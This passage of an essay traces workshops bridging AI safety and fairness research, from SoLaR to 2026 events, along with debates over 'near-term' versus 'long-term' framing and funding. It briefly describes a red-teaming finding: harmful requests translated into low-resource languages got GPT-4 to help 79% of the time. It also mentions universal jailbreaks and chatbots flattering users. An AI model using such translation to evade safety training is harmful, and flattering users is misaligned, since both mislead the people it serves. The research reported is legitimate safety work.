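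NeurIPS's *Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research (SoLaR)* (2023) had a more mixed programme than any NeurIPS event from 2015 to 2019. It lists twelve organisers, including David Krueger, who had helped run the 2017 alignment workshop, and Su Lin Blodgett, who studies how language technology harms social groups. Deborah Raji, known for auditing facial recognition, spoke about assessing harms in the real world. Andy Zou spoke about "universal jailbreaks", attacks that get many chatbots to ignore their safety training. Owain Evans, who had spoken at the 2017 workshop, gave the last talk. Roger Grosse, who worked on alignment, and Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, who worked on fairness, sat on the same hour-long panel.

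The paper chosen for the best-paper talk concerned both fairness and security. Zheng-Xin Yong, Cristina Menghini and Stephen Bach translated harmful English requests into languages with little training data, and OpenAI's GPT-4 then gave usable help 79% of the time. Speakers of those languages had always had worse language technology, a familiar fairness problem. Because anyone can use a free translation program, neglecting those languages had also become a security problem for everybody.

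Two other papers studied problems that concern both communities. Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel, who had proposed the 2011 definition of fairness with Cynthia Dwork and Moritz Hardt, wrote one of them with four others. It presents a method for choosing prompts that puts statistical limits on how bad the worst answers can be and on how much quality varies between groups of users. The other paper examined a technique for deleting people's data, which splits the training data among several models so that a developer who has to delete something need only retrain the model that used it. The researchers found that this can make the system less fair. That could happen if, for example, a developer splits 100 examples from a small group evenly among ten models, because each model then learns about that group from only ten examples.

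The organisers of the second workshop, in December 2024, wanted dialogue between "the AI safety and FATE" communities, according to NeurIPS's *Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research (SoLaR)* (2024). They also planned an hour-long panel on whether it was responsible to keep pursuing more general and capable models. SoLaR's *List of accepted papers* gives the panellists as Yoshua Bengio, by then a prominent voice on catastrophic risk, Margaret Mitchell, a leading AI ethics researcher, and Jeff Clune. The two communities could disagree substantially on the panel's question, but the programme doesn't show whether they did.

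Bengio and Been Kim, who gave the opening talk, had both been on the programme of Minding the Gap five years earlier.

In 2025 SoLaR moved to the Conference on Language Modeling (COLM) in Montreal. SoLaR (2025) lists talks by Golnoosh Farnadi, a fairness researcher, and David Duvenaud, who had helped organise the Barcelona reliability workshop and the 2017 alignment workshop. Duvenaud's talk was about power-seeking by states and institutions after AGI, a subject closer to the concerns of many AI ethics researchers than most alignment talks are. The organisers put technical and sociotechnical papers in separate tracks with different reviewers, which divided people by method, but bias and alignment were both in the technical track.

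The day before, Nicholas Carlini of the AI company Anthropic had spoken at COLM's main conference on whether language models were worth their harms. CNTR's *Imagining Dystopias* (2025) reports that he covered later risks as well as harms people already faced, such as chatbots flattering their users. Attendees could hear about both without choosing a workshop.

### NeurIPS and ICML in 2025 and 2026

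NeurIPS 2025 did not include SoLaR, but it still had a mixed workshop, ResponsibleFM, held in Mexico City on 30 November. Bengio gave a keynote on safety and social impact, and Diyi Yang gave one on socially aware models. Kush Varshney of IBM, who had edited the proceedings of the 2016 interpretability workshop with Kim, also gave a keynote. A workshop on unreliable data continued the theme of reliability, but none of the organisers, speakers or panellists NeurIPS lists for it appear as organisers or speakers in the known programmes of the earlier reliability workshops.

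Trustworthy AI for Good was one of 44 workshops that ICML (2026) announced for its July 2026 conference. ICML's *Trustworthy AI for Good Workshop* distinguished the two communities in a new way, describing safety researchers as studying what a single model can do, and researchers on social good and policy as studying what models do across whole populations. A hiring program that wrongly rejects 3% of applicants is a nuisance if one firm uses it, since the applicants can try elsewhere. If every firm uses it, the same 3% may never get a job, although tests of the program itself would give the same results in both cases.

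The speakers listed for ICML's *Trustworthy AI for Good* (2026) include Joel Leibo of Google DeepMind, Maksym Andriushchenko, who studies the safety of language models, and Bengio, who was due to speak by video. Discrimination is not among the headings in the call for papers, but the programme did include some fairness researchers. Oana Ignat, one of the speakers, had worked with two of the organisers, Joan Nwatu and Rada Mihalcea, on why image-recognition models do worse on photographs from poorer households.

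AFAA, a workshop at ICLR 2026, started from fairness and extended it to alignment and AI agents. One of its topics, fairness in learning people's preferences, concerns both communities, because alignment researchers developed this kind of training and fairness researchers have spent years studying how averages can hide differences between groups. If 90 of 100 raters prefer a blunt answer and 10 find it insulting, a reward model trained on all their choices will favour bluntness, and the average will not show whether those 10 people all belong to the same minority.

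NeurIPS (2026) accepted 102 of 454 valid workshop proposals, to be held in Sydney, Paris and Atlanta from 11 to 13 December 2026. SoLaR is not on the preliminary list, and no workshop title contains the word "fairness". The closest to a joint event is a second Trustworthy AI for Good workshop, in Paris. The NeurIPS abstract, *Trustworthy AI for Good (AI4GOOD) Workshop*, lists unequal access, gaps in accountability and the concentration of power among the risks, a broader list than in July. It doesn't list any speakers.

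SoLaR's absence may mean only that its organisers did not apply, or that NeurIPS rejected their proposal along with more than three quarters of the others. But NeurIPS also introduced a limit of eight organisers per workshop, and SoLaR had twelve in both 2023 and 2024. The limit is harder to meet for a team that needs several people from each community than for a team from one field.

### Are "near-term" and "long-term" the right categories?

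Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, both at Cambridge, argued in a 2019 article, *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, that splitting the debate into two camps was a mistake and that the connections deserved more attention. One connection is institutional, since a regulator that learns to inspect hiring programs gains staff, legal powers and experience that it could later use on far more capable systems. Without such a regulator, someone will have to create one quickly when those systems arrive.

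Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone went further in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, a paper at AIES in 2020. They argued that the two labels run together four differences:

- whether the systems in question exist now or would be much more advanced
- whether the effects come soon or in the distant future
- whether people understand the effects well or can only speculate about them
- whether the effects are of any size or extremely large

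A concern can easily be near-term in one sense and long-term in another. A policing program in use today could shape a district for fifty years. Someone who expects superintelligence in five years is worried about advanced systems and speculative, extreme effects, but not about the distant future. Calling the concern about policing "near-term" and the concern about superintelligence "long-term" hides what the people who hold them disagree about, and "long-term" is also misleading about when this person expects superintelligence.

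The two papers partly disagree. Bridging near-term and long-term concerns assumes there are two sides, but Prunkl and Whittlestone thought there were more than two positions. I find their account more accurate. But it is less useful for predicting who will work together, because people choose co-authors partly by conference, employer and friendship, and those did divide roughly in two.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend starting from shared problems, without first trying to merge communities or moral outlooks. They warn against "compartmentalized coexistence", in which groups share a venue but hold parallel sessions, or divide up the work without asking how the parts affect each other. Much of what happened between 2015 and 2019 fits that description. The SoLaR experiment with translated requests supports their approach, since nobody had to decide what they thought about superintelligence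 before doing it.

### Power, money and values

Some critics think this treats a conflict as a misunderstanding. Roytburg and Miller summarise one complaint as the "distraction argument", which holds that attention to unlikely catastrophes diverts money and talent from harms that marginalised people already suffer, and makes their claims wait. They also describe a complaint from the other side, that calls for justice are often too vague for an engineer to act on.

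Silva and Oduro argue, more radically, that the safety movement treats the well-being of a white, wealthy elite as if it were the well-being of humanity, an argument that draws on the philosopher Sylvia Wynter. As a result, they say, the movement classes harm to Black people as "bias" and harm to everyone as a catastrophe. Following Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, they trace the movement's ideas about intelligence back to eugenics. They also point out that most AI companies' safety frameworks require action if a model could help build biological weapons but not if it discriminates on a large scale. The chipmaker NVIDIA and the AI company Cohere are exceptions.

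They found that none of the 2,182 safety abstracts named Black or African-diaspora communities. They acknowledge that this follows partly from their definitions, which put most work on social bias under ethics. But they also checked the wording of all 254 papers focused on race, whatever their category, and only three described racial harm in the language of safety. The pattern held even for papers showing that safety measures, such as filters for toxic language, harmed speakers of African American English.

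Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, answered such criticism bluntly when asked about dangers such as biometric surveillance. He said that once everybody is extinct, all other issues cease to matter. This is true, but it justifies putting extinction first only for someone who also thinks that extinction is reasonably likely and that more work would make it less likely. It is also no reason to leave discrimination out of a safety framework, because a company can test for both discrimination and extinction risks.

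A better reply is that the origins of an argument do not determine whether it is correct, and that people who have never heard of the movement's founders can worry about losing control of a machine. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also object to critics who attribute bad intentions to those founders, and to the assumption that all safety researchers are strong longtermists, people who give overriding weight to the far future. Silva and Oduro's own count supports them on the second point. If so few safety papers are mainly about catastrophic risks, a belief in averting the apocalypse does not explain much of the field's daily work.

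The count also fits poorly with the distraction argument. Ethics kept a share of 5% to 7% of accepted papers while safety grew thirteenfold, so safety research did not visibly displace ethics research overall. The ethics share did fall at the general conferences, however, and the critics are more concerned with money and political attention than with papers.

Safety researchers could afford to meet among themselves. Open Philanthropy recommended $166,500 for a separate two-day alignment workshop just before NeurIPS 2023, the conference that hosted the first SoLaR workshop. For ICML 2025, Good Ventures' *International Conference on Machine Learning — AI Governance Workshop* (2025) records a much smaller grant of $12,545 for a workshop that brought machine learning researchers together with policy experts. A standalone event costs more than one held in a room the conference provides, so the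 difference between the grants doesn't measure the funder's priorities.

Closer cooperation might not satisfy the critics. Silva and Oduro worry that readers will take their findings as an argument for absorbing research on race into safety on the terms safety researchers already use. Fabian Rogers and his neighbours could have objected to a joint project on facial recognition for much the same reason.

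### Looking for a collaboration that began at one of the events

The most promising grant went to Percy Liang, who had spoken at the 2015 symposium and helped organise two of the reliability workshops. Good Ventures' *Stanford University — Language Model Evaluations* (2023) records $250,000 for an engineer on HELM, Liang's project to test language models for capabilities, safety and fairness together. Open Philanthropy recommended the grant as part of its work on risks from advanced AI, so a funder concerned with long-term risk was paying for research that included fairness. But the grant record doesn't mention any workshop, and Liang had already received a safety grant months before the symposium, from a 2015 programme that Open Philanthropy helped fund.

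Liang's paper with Fereshte Khani and Aditi Raghunathan on unequal error rates is no better evidence that the two communities worked together afterwards. The three had finished a version before the New Orleans workshop accepted it, and Khani and Raghunathan were both Liang's doctoral students.

The joint tutorial that Silvia Chiappa and Jan Leike gave a month after that workshop probably did not result from it. ICML would have had to choose its tutorials well before the workshop met, and the two already worked for the same company.

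SoLaR has the strongest personal links to the earlier events, through Krueger and Duvenaud. But both came from the safety side, and SoLaR's organisers did not credit the earlier events in its programmes or calls for papers. By 2023, anyone working on language models also had reasons, absent in 2017, to hold such a workshop.
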